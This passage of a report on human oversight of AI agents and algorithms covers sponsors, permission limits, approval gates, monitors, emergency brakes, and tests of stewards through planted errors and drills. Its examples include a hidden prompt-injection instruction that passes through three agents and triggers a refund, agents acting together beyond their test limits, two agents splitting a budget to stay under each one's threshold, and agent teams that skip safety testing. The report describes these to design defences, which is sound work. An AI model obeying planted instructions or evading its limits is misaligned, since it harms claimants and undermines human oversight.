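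Darapaneni and colleagues imagine three agents that handle complaints for an Indian revenue department. A citizen attaches a scanned document containing an instruction to refund 5,000 rupees, which the software can read but people cannot see. The first agent includes the instruction in its summary. The second treats the summary as part of the file and requests the refund. The third can then pay it without any person having decided to, even though every agent has worked as designed.

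### How much one person can check

Suppose the benefits office runs 1,000 agents and each takes 60 actions an hour. A person who spends 30 seconds on each action can check 120 an hour:

1,000 × 60 = 60,000 actions an hour

120 / 60,000 = 0.2%

Checking every action of a thousand agents would take 500 people working without a break. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) accepts in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) that continuous human oversight of all agents' work "becomes impractical at scale". A thousand agents is a realistic number. In August 2026, METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, published an account of OpenAI agents acting together outside their test limits, and Financial Express' *'Insider risks'* reports that the incident involved over a thousand agents.

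Random checks are a slow way to find a fault. If one agent gets everything wrong, it produces 60 of the 60,000 actions, or 0.1%. The chance that an hour's 120 checks include at least one of them is:

1 − 0.999¹²⁰ ≈ 11%

After an eight-hour day, the chance is still only 62%, and the agent has taken 480 wrong actions. The steward would do better to compare the agents' totals, because an agent that pays out ten times as much as the others would stand out within an hour or two.

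Organisations use or propose four arrangements to make up for how little a person can check.

| Arrangement | What the steward still decides | If the responsible person leaves or is away |
|---|---|---|
| A named sponsor for each agent | Whether the agent is still needed and whether to disable it | A manager or second sponsor has to take over |
| Permissions set in advance | Which tools, data and sums of money the agents may use | The limits still apply, but nobody adjusts them |
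| Approval for irreversible acts | Which acts need approval and who gives it | The act waits, or the software refuses it |
| Automated monitors | What triggers an alert and how to respond | Alerts go unanswered unless a deputy gets them or software halts the agent |

### A sponsor for every agent

Companies use Microsoft's Entra to control who can log in to which systems. Entra can now give an agent its own identity, much like an employee's account. Microsoft requires each of these identities to have at least one sponsor. The sponsor is accountable for the agent's purpose and decides whether to keep it, while an owner handles the technical setup and passwords.

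Sponsors have part of a steward's power. According to Entra Diff (2026), which tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation, they can disable an agent or reversibly delete it, but they cannot change its settings. Only an owner or administrator can bring it back. This division is sensible because a company can let more people stop an agent if a mistaken stop is easy to undo. But to know when to use this power, sponsors also need information about what the agent has been doing, which being listed in a directory does not give them.

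The named person may be the wrong one. Simform, a software firm, points out that an agent's creator becomes its sponsor by default. That is reasonable for an agent that sorts its creator's email, but the developer of an agent that pays benefits may know little about the rules on benefits.

When a sponsor leaves, Entra automatically passes the role to the sponsor's manager, according to Microsoft's *Manage agent identities in your organization*. This keeps agents from being left without a sponsor, but Microsoft's *Configure Lifecycle Workflows for Sponsor Mover/Leaver Scenarios* warns that the transfer happens without notice unless the company has set up notifications. A manager could inherit 30 agents without knowing they exist. The notifications go to managers and co-sponsors when a sponsor changes roles or leaves, but not when a sponsor takes a two-week holiday. To cover a holiday, the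 office needs a second sponsor who is available and knows what the agents do.

Singapore's framework is less strict about naming a person. IMDA recommends tying each agent's identity to a person, a department or a supervising agent. If an agent is tied to a supervising agent, someone still has to find the person responsible for the supervising agent before anyone can be held to account.

The office may lack a steward even if every agent has a diligent sponsor. If 50 people sponsor 20 agents each, there may be no sponsor who sees what all 1,000 are doing together. PwC Singapore, one of IMDA's case studies, makes one "use case owner" accountable for a report-writing system that contains three agents. That is closer to stewardship because the owner is responsible for the whole use case, including whether people oversee it properly.

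### Limits that hold when nobody is watching

Singapore launched its framework for AI agents in January 2026. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) presents it as guidance under which people are ultimately accountable. The May revision, which drew on feedback from more than 60 companies, advises organisations to give an agent only the tools and data it needs, and to enforce this in software instead of relying on written instructions to the agent. An agent with no access to the payment system cannot make payments, even if it misreads an instruction not to.

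In another of IMDA's case studies, a person sets such limits without checking each action. At Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data privacy company, an agent runs the monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director issues an authorisation that specifies which employee records the agent may use, the limits on expense claims and the maximum total it may transfer. Secure hardware blocks anything outside these limits. Each authorisation covers only one run, so no permanent permission remains if the director resigns.

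Limits are harder to maintain when agents pass work to one another. Darapaneni and colleagues propose that an agent should never be able to pass on more authority than it has. In their refund example, the second agent has no right to make payments, so it cannot give the third agent permission to issue the refund. The refund fails even if no filter recognises the hidden text as an attack.

They also estimate how much this rule helps. If each handover has an 8% chance of widening what the next agent may do, the chance that the final action exceeds the original authority after eight handovers is:

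1 − 0.92⁸ ≈ 49%

If software blocks 95% of these expansions at each handover, the figure falls to 3.2%. If a further check just before the action blocks 90% of the remainder, it falls to 0.3%. The rates are invented, and the formula assumes the handovers are independent, which they would not be if one attacker had planted instructions for the whole chain. The rule also doesn't stop an agent that misunderstands its goal but stays within its permissions. In the same model, that happens in 34% of eight-step tasks, so someone still has to check the results.

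Limits on individual agents may not limit what they do as a group. Darapaneni and colleagues describe two purchasing agents that learn to split a budget so that neither exceeds its own threshold. Many small payments can have the same effect. If each agent in the benefits office may pay up to £50 without approval, 1,000 agents paying once a minute could spend £3 million in an hour without any of them breaking the rule. The steward therefore needs to limit the total that all the agents together may pay.

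### Approval for acts nobody can undo

IMDA recommends human approval for high-stakes or irreversible acts, such as making payments or permanently deleting data, and for unusual behaviour. This brings back case reviewers, with the weaknesses that experiments have found in their work. It also takes a lot of staff unless few acts need approval. If 1% of the 60,000 hourly actions need it, reviewing them will occupy five people full time. One person can keep up only if the share is 0.2% or less.

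The steward's main task is then to decide which of an agent's actions need approval. Dayos, an automation company in IMDA's case studies, did this for its own IT requests by asking how bad a mistake would be, whether staff could reverse it and whether human review was realistic. An agent handles 60% of requests, such as password resets, by itself, and a reviewer audits a selection every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent proposes a solution and an engineer must approve it. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

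Dayos describes everything in the first group as fully reversible, which seems too optimistic because the group includes requests for access to systems. If the agent grants access to the wrong person, Dayos can withdraw it at the next audit, but by then that person may have copied confidential files. Darapaneni and colleagues make the same point about email, which people may have read before the sender recalls it. A steward should ask whether the office can reverse an act's consequences as well as the database entry.

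An organisation can reduce the number of approval requests by letting people approve a type of action once. Tencent's coding agent, also among IMDA's cases, lets users permanently approve a command for a project, though a later command that looks suspicious needs fresh approval. A permanent approval can remain in force after the person who gave it has left, so someone needs to review these approvals.

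IMDA recommends that the software refuse the action by default if the reviewers can't be reached. Refusing is safe when the action would delete data. But refusing a benefit payment on Friday evening may leave a claimant without money until Monday, so the office also needs reviewers on call.

### Monitors that alert a person

Software can check every action and alert a person to the suspicious ones. IMDA suggests alerts for events such as attempts at unauthorised access, and also suggests using agents to monitor other agents. But when nearly all actions are harmless, even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms. Suppose 60 of the 60,000 hourly actions are wrong, and the monitor detects 90% of those but also flags 1% of the harmless ones:

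0.90 × 60 = 54 correct alerts

0.01 × 59,940 ≈ 599 false alarms

Only about one alert in 12 is correct, and there are more than five times as many alerts as one person can check. To cut the total to 120 without missing more errors, the monitor would have to flag only 0.11% of harmless actions. If it cannot, the steward must hire more people or accept that more errors will go unnoticed.

The monitor may also share the weaknesses of the agents it watches. Darapaneni and colleagues therefore want at least one check in any chain of agents to use an independent source. In the benefits office, that check could compare payments with bank records instead of with another agent's summary.

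Some faults need a response before anyone can read an alert. Darapaneni and colleagues propose circuit breakers, software that halts an agent when it exceeds a budget or repeatedly attempts forbidden actions. They want the organisation's governance body, rather than a developer, to set the conditions for halting an agent, and they want the system to record each halt. A breaker works even when the steward is asleep, but somebody still has to decide whether to restart the agent.

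### When agents leave safety to each other

Agents in a team may check less than one agent working alone. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to write software that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to choose how many missed cases to accept. Sometimes one agent did the whole job, and sometimes a manager agent divided it among eight others.

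With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models tested, the teams' software caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. In another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A steward therefore cannot assume that a more capable model will make a safer team, or that a team safe at one task will be safe at another.

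Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the agents' records to find out why. Teams were less likely to test the finished sepsis software on real data, to notice that it would harm patients, and to try to fix it when they did notice. These three differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap in the sepsis task but much less of the gap in the news task. Agents tended to keep to their own part of the work, as their instructions usually require.

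In the sepsis task, neither making every agent responsible for safety nor having agents review each other's work closed the gap. Naming one of the eight agents as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the software, raised the share of cases caught by about 26 points on average, though the lead was unreliable with two of the models. Combining a lead with a written safety specification from the manager agent was the most reliable arrangement and raised the share by 32 points.

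The safety lead was itself an AI agent, so the experiment is direct evidence only about how to organise agents. By analogy, it suggests something about human stewards, because naming a lead with authority worked better than a general instruction that everyone was responsible. But the lead could read the whole program quickly and had no career to protect, advantages that a human steward of 1,000 agents lacks. An office could use such a lead as one of its controls, but a person would still need to set the lead's authority and check its results.

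### Should agents run if nobody can stop them in time?

Darapaneni and colleagues expect the human role to shrink to defining what agents may do and handling exceptions. On this view, the benefits steward sets permissions and spending limits, decides which actions need approval, and reviews totals. This role carries considerable power and does not require anyone to watch 60,000 actions an hour.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, wants a person to keep more direct control. In an essay on 10 October 2026, he argued that companies should treat advanced models like insiders who might make mistakes or be compromised. Mijares Torres (2026), in *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella calls for 'emergency brake' on advanced AI*, reports his central demand that an authorized person be able to halt a model at any moment, even partway through a task. NDTV Profit's *'AI Models Must Be Governed Like Insider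 Threats'* (2026) adds that the model should not be able to give itself permissions or override its safeguards. Otherwise an agent could undo the steward's decision to stop it.

A steward with an emergency brake may still not use it in time. The 1,000 agents take 1,000 actions a minute, so if the steward needs five minutes to notice a fault and stop them, they will have taken 5,000 actions. That may be acceptable if they are drafting letters, but if they are stopping people's benefits, thousands of claimants could lose income. This supports going further than Nadella does and ruling out some uses if no person can stop the agents in time.

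The stricter rule, if applied to everything, would forbid some useful automation, such as emergency braking in cars and trading blocks that act faster than anyone could use a kill function. A system can be safe without a fast human response if something else reliably limits the harm. But automatic limits work best on things that software can count, such as the total paid in an hour, and are much worse at detecting that an agent has misunderstood a claimant's circumstances.

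The benefits office could therefore let agents collect documents and make small payments under a shared spending limit while the steward watches the totals. It should not let them refuse or stop benefits on their own. Limiting the number of refusals would cap how many people a fault could harm, but each wrongful refusal could still leave someone unable to pay their rent before the steward saw a pattern.

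## How can an organisation tell whether its stewards are effective?

An organisation can test parts of a steward's job by planting errors, rehearsing a suspension and comparing past decisions with what later happened. It cannot yet rely on outside evidence that stewardship works, because no published study seems to compare outcomes with and without a stewardship programme for algorithms.

In healthcare, where such programmes are most common, Hussein and colleagues conclude that there is too little data to tell whether AI governance structures improve outcomes, and they call for randomised trials. *Artificial Intelligence Governance in Health Systems* (Alami, Pozelli Sabio and colleagues, 2026) rated 19 published frameworks from 1 to 7 on how well they addressed implementation, including its costs and likely obstacles, and 17 of them scored 3 or less.

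Trials of the software itself are feasible. *Applying Clinical Decision Support Design Best Practices* (2021) compared a carefully designed alert with a commercial one. Both prompted clinicians to prescribe a beta-blocker, a heart drug. Clinicians engaged with 66 of the 106 carefully designed alerts and 17 of the 59 commercial ones. They prescribed the drug after 15 of the carefully designed alerts and none of the commercial ones. But neither group had a steward whose effect the trial could measure.

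### What antibiotic stewardship achieved

The closest evidence on stewardship comes from antibiotic prescribing. Cochrane's *Improving how physicians working in hospital settings prescribe antibiotics* summarises a 2017 review by Davey and colleagues, which covered 221 studies, including 58 randomised trials. The table gives the trials' main results.

| Outcome | Without the programme | With the programme | Certainty |
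|---|---|---|---|
| Patients treated according to the hospital's antibiotic policy | 43% | 58% | High |
| Length of antibiotic treatment | 11.0 days | About 9 days | High |
| Deaths | 11% | 11% | Moderate |
| Length of hospital stay | – | 1.1 days shorter | Moderate |

Many of the trials had weaknesses, but Davey and colleagues found similar results when they used only the most reliable ones. They thought more trials comparing a stewardship programme with none were unlikely to change their conclusions. They were much less sure about the effect on resistant bacteria, a main reason for having stewardship, because results varied too widely between studies.

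Later reviews reached similar conclusions. In *Association Between Antimicrobial Stewardship Programs and Antibiotic Use Globally* (2023), Zay Ya, Win and colleagues link the programmes to 10% fewer antibiotic prescriptions and 28% lower consumption. They also found signs that studies with disappointing results had gone unpublished, so the true effects may be smaller. *Understanding antibiotic prescribing in the inpatient setting* (2026) reports a 21% improvement in appropriate prescribing and ranks feedback to doctors as the most effective technique.

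These results may not apply to the stewardship of algorithms. Most of the trials tested advice, reminders or feedback that helped doctors prescribe better. A doctor can respond to feedback the next day, but a steward who finds a fault in a bought model may have to wait for the provider to fix it. The hospitals also had a lot to improve, since more than half of patients were not receiving the treatment that hospital policy recommended. A steward has much less to improve in a model that is wrong in 2% of cases.

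Suspending a model is more like the restrictive antibiotic programmes, which set rules that doctors had to follow. These worked too, but seven studies raised concerns that they delayed treatment or damaged trust between infection specialists and other doctors. A trial of algorithmic stewardship should therefore measure the harm from unnecessary suspensions as well as the harm from faults. A large hospital group could run such a trial by introducing stewards at randomly chosen hospitals first.

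### What counts as effective?

Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. This can mean that people take over when the system fails, catch its errors or, most ambitiously, work with the system to do better than either would alone. A benefits office might do the first well, switching smoothly to its fallback during a power cut, but never notice that its model flags one group too often.

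The EU's AI Act requires that people can oversee high-risk systems effectively, but there is no agreed threshold for "effective". *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways to test compliance. An auditor can use a checklist to confirm, for example, that the overseer has been trained and that there is a stop button. In an empirical test, people oversee the system for a set period while researchers record whether they notice bad outputs and intervene correctly.

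The checklist costs little, but an office can pass it by having a stop button even if nobody would press it in time. The empirical test measures what overseers do, but it requires money and expertise in psychology or a related field, and a result from one workplace may not apply in another. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, for instance by testing where the checklist gives no clear answer. Testing only those cases could miss an office that clearly passes the checklist but has an ineffective steward, so high-risk systems probably need some testing even when they pass.

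They warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, because an organisation can always argue afterwards that its approach was the best possible. If the organisation writes down a pass mark before each test, that argument is harder to make.

### Planting errors

Airports have long tested their security staff by planting false threats. In threat image projection, software adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's bag, usually in 1% to 4% of bags. Screeners press a button when they suspect a prohibited item and learn immediately whether the software had planted one. If it had, they check the bag again without the false image. The planted images also give screeners practice at spotting threats they rarely see. In the EU, screeners who score below a threshold must have extra training.

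*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed nearly 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. It compared screeners' scores on these images with the results of almost 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who caught more planted images also did better in the covert tests, so the scores do reflect a useful skill. But screeners caught only 79% of the real items, a lower share than for the planted images, so a score of 90% on planted images does not mean that a screener would find 90% of real weapons.

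Some planted images are easy to spot because they look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 images and judged 34% to have a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The share was 65% when the software had placed the item among loose objects in a tray and 8% when it had placed it in a bag. Screeners might learn to look for these flaws instead of weapons.

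A benefits office could avoid obvious fakes by reusing real claims that its model had wrongly flagged, with the names and dates changed. These may still be too easy, since the office knows only about the errors that somebody caught. The test queue must also be separate from the payment system, so that a planted claim never leads to a real payment.

Suppose the office adds 50 wrongly flagged claims to its officers' queue over eight working days, which is about 3% of what they review. The officers catch 40, or 80%. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives the range of true detection rates that fits this result:

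[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share caught (0.80), n is the number planted (50), and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval is about 67% to 89%. If the office had set a pass mark of 70%, it could not be confident that its officers had met it. Catching 160 of 200 would narrow the interval to 74% to 85%.

Comparing individuals takes more data. Buser and colleagues found that an airport needs about 100 planted images per screener for a rough comparison, and on average more than 200 if a low score has consequences such as compulsory training. With only 25 planted claims each, the two officers' scores could easily differ by chance. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (2005) also recommends a large library of representative items. Over the four years that Buser and colleagues studied, average scores rose, perhaps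 partly because screeners had come to recognise the images. This made it harder to tell good screeners from very good ones, so the researchers advise airports to replace the easiest images when the average approaches 90%.

A detection score also does not measure false alarms. An officer who rejected every flag would catch all 50 planted errors while paying every fraudulent claim in the queue. The office should therefore include claims that the model flagged correctly and count how many of those flags the officers reject.

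These checks test only the case reviewers. Internal audit could test the steward by altering a copy of the daily totals so that the model appears to flag one group 40% more often than another, then seeing whether she notices within the five working days her charter allows.

### Rehearsing a suspension

A stop drill measures how long it takes to get from the first warning to a stopped system and a working fallback. The charter described earlier gives the steward, Helen Marsh, one hour to suspend the model if it flags more than 420 claims in a day. These are the invented results of an unannounced drill:

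| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:00 | Internal audit sends Marsh a false total of 430 flagged claims |
| 10:25 | She reads it |
| 10:50 | She decides to suspend the model |
| 11:05 | The model stops |
| 11:40 | Officers start checking a random sample of claims |

The fallback began 35 minutes after the model stopped, five minutes over the office's limit. The office would not have found this delay by testing the switch alone. Marsh took 25 minutes to read the message, so an alarm on her phone would probably help more than a faster switch.

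The office should also run the fallback for a whole day, because problems such as a backlog of payments may not appear in the first hour. Officers who have worked only with flagged claims may also struggle to choose and judge a random sample. Gaube and colleagues warn that relying on AI can erode the expertise people need to oversee it. The office should hold another drill while Marsh is on holiday, to test whether her deputy has the right passwords.

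Good drill results can mislead. If staff know the date of a drill, it tests the equipment but not whether anyone is watching. Even an unannounced drill usually has a clear signal and a correct response. A real fault may start with a doubtful figure and a chief executive who wants the model to keep running, and Marsh could hesitate then even after passing every drill.

### Checking overrides against outcomes

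An override rate alone does not show whether reviewers are catching errors. In *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025) examined about 1,500 kinds of pop-up alert at the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group. Eleven of these produced nearly half of all overrides. Staff overrode eight of the eleven steadily, at rates of 86% to 99%, and an expert panel traced the causes to design, regulation and workflow. For instance, staff overrode one alert about suicidal thoughts 98% of the time. It could appear because of an old diagnosis of depression, even if the patient had come in for something else.

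Such rates may reflect the alerts more than the staff, and figures alone may not explain why they change. Overrides of an alert about isolating infectious patients rose sharply in April 2023, although technicians found no error in its logic. Interviews with staff linked the rise to several factors, including the end of universal masking. Al Wahsh and colleagues did not measure whether correcting alerts improved patients' health.

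To find out whether overrides help, an office has to check random samples of the flags its officers rejected and the flags they accepted. Suppose officers reject 60 of the day's 210 flags and accept 150. From the rechecks, the office estimates that 70% of the rejections and 90% of the acceptances were right.

| | Flag was wrong | Flag was right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer rejected the flag | 42 | 18 | 60 |
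| Officer accepted the flag | 15 | 135 | 150 |
| Total | 57 | 153 | 210 |

The model made 57 errors among these flags. The officers corrected 42 of them but introduced 18 new ones, which leaves 33, so their review is useful. If a manager then asked for more overrides and the officers rejected another 30 correct flags, the override rate would rise from 29% to 43%. That may look like more independent judgement, but the number of errors would rise to 63, more than if nobody had reviewed the flags.

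Appeals are a poor substitute for these rechecks because some people who are wrongly refused never appeal, and nobody appeals against a payment they should not have received. The monthly recheck in Marsh's charter also misses wrong payments because it covers only refusals, so the office should add a sample of the flags that officers rejected.

### The steward who never suspends anything

An organisation should keep a record of every system that its stewards suspended, refused to approve or retired, with the reasons. The totals are hard to interpret. A steward who has never suspended a system may oversee a good one, may have missed its faults, or may lack the power to act. If serious faults occur on average once every two years, there is a 61% chance that a given year will have none, so a year without suspensions is weak evidence of whether the steward is effective.

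The record is more useful alongside the other tests. If Marsh's triggers went off four times last year and she left the model running each time, an auditor can read her reasons and check whether later results supported them. If no trigger went off, the auditor can check whether she noticed the planted fault and how quickly she stopped the model in the drill. A steward who passes both tests and has no suspensions on record probably has a sound model. A steward who noticed the fault but waited three days for permission lacks the power to act on her own judgement.

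A committee that refuses many proposals may be strict, or departments may keep proposing poor software. The number of known faults often rises in a steward's first year because someone has started looking for them. An organisation that treats this rise as failure gives its stewards a reason to look less carefully.

### How much testing is worth the cost

For the benefits office, a year of testing might take this much staff time:

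| Test | Hours a year |
|---|---|
| Preparing 200 planted claims, at 15 minutes each | 50 |
| Reviewing them, at 3 minutes each | 10 |
| Rechecking 100 refusals and 100 rejected flags a month | 120 |
| Two half-day drills with three people | 24 |
| Total | 204 |

This is a little over five weeks of one person's work. The fault in the earlier example wrongly flagged 30 people a day. If the tests helped the office find it after five working days instead of 60, they would spare 1,650 people a wrongful flag and take about seven minutes of staff time for each person spared.

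The same programme would be excessive for software that summarises meeting notes, where a yearly checklist may be enough. Between these extremes, the effort should depend on how many people a fault could affect, how badly it could hurt them and how long it might go unnoticed. An office that can run only one test should probably recheck past decisions, because this uses real cases and can reveal faults that nobody thought to plant.

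Langer and colleagues also leave open how often to repeat tests, for example after every software update or change of staff. Repeating every test each time would be expensive. The office could instead plant a few dozen claims after an update to check whether officers still recognise the model's errors, and hold a drill when a new steward or deputy starts.
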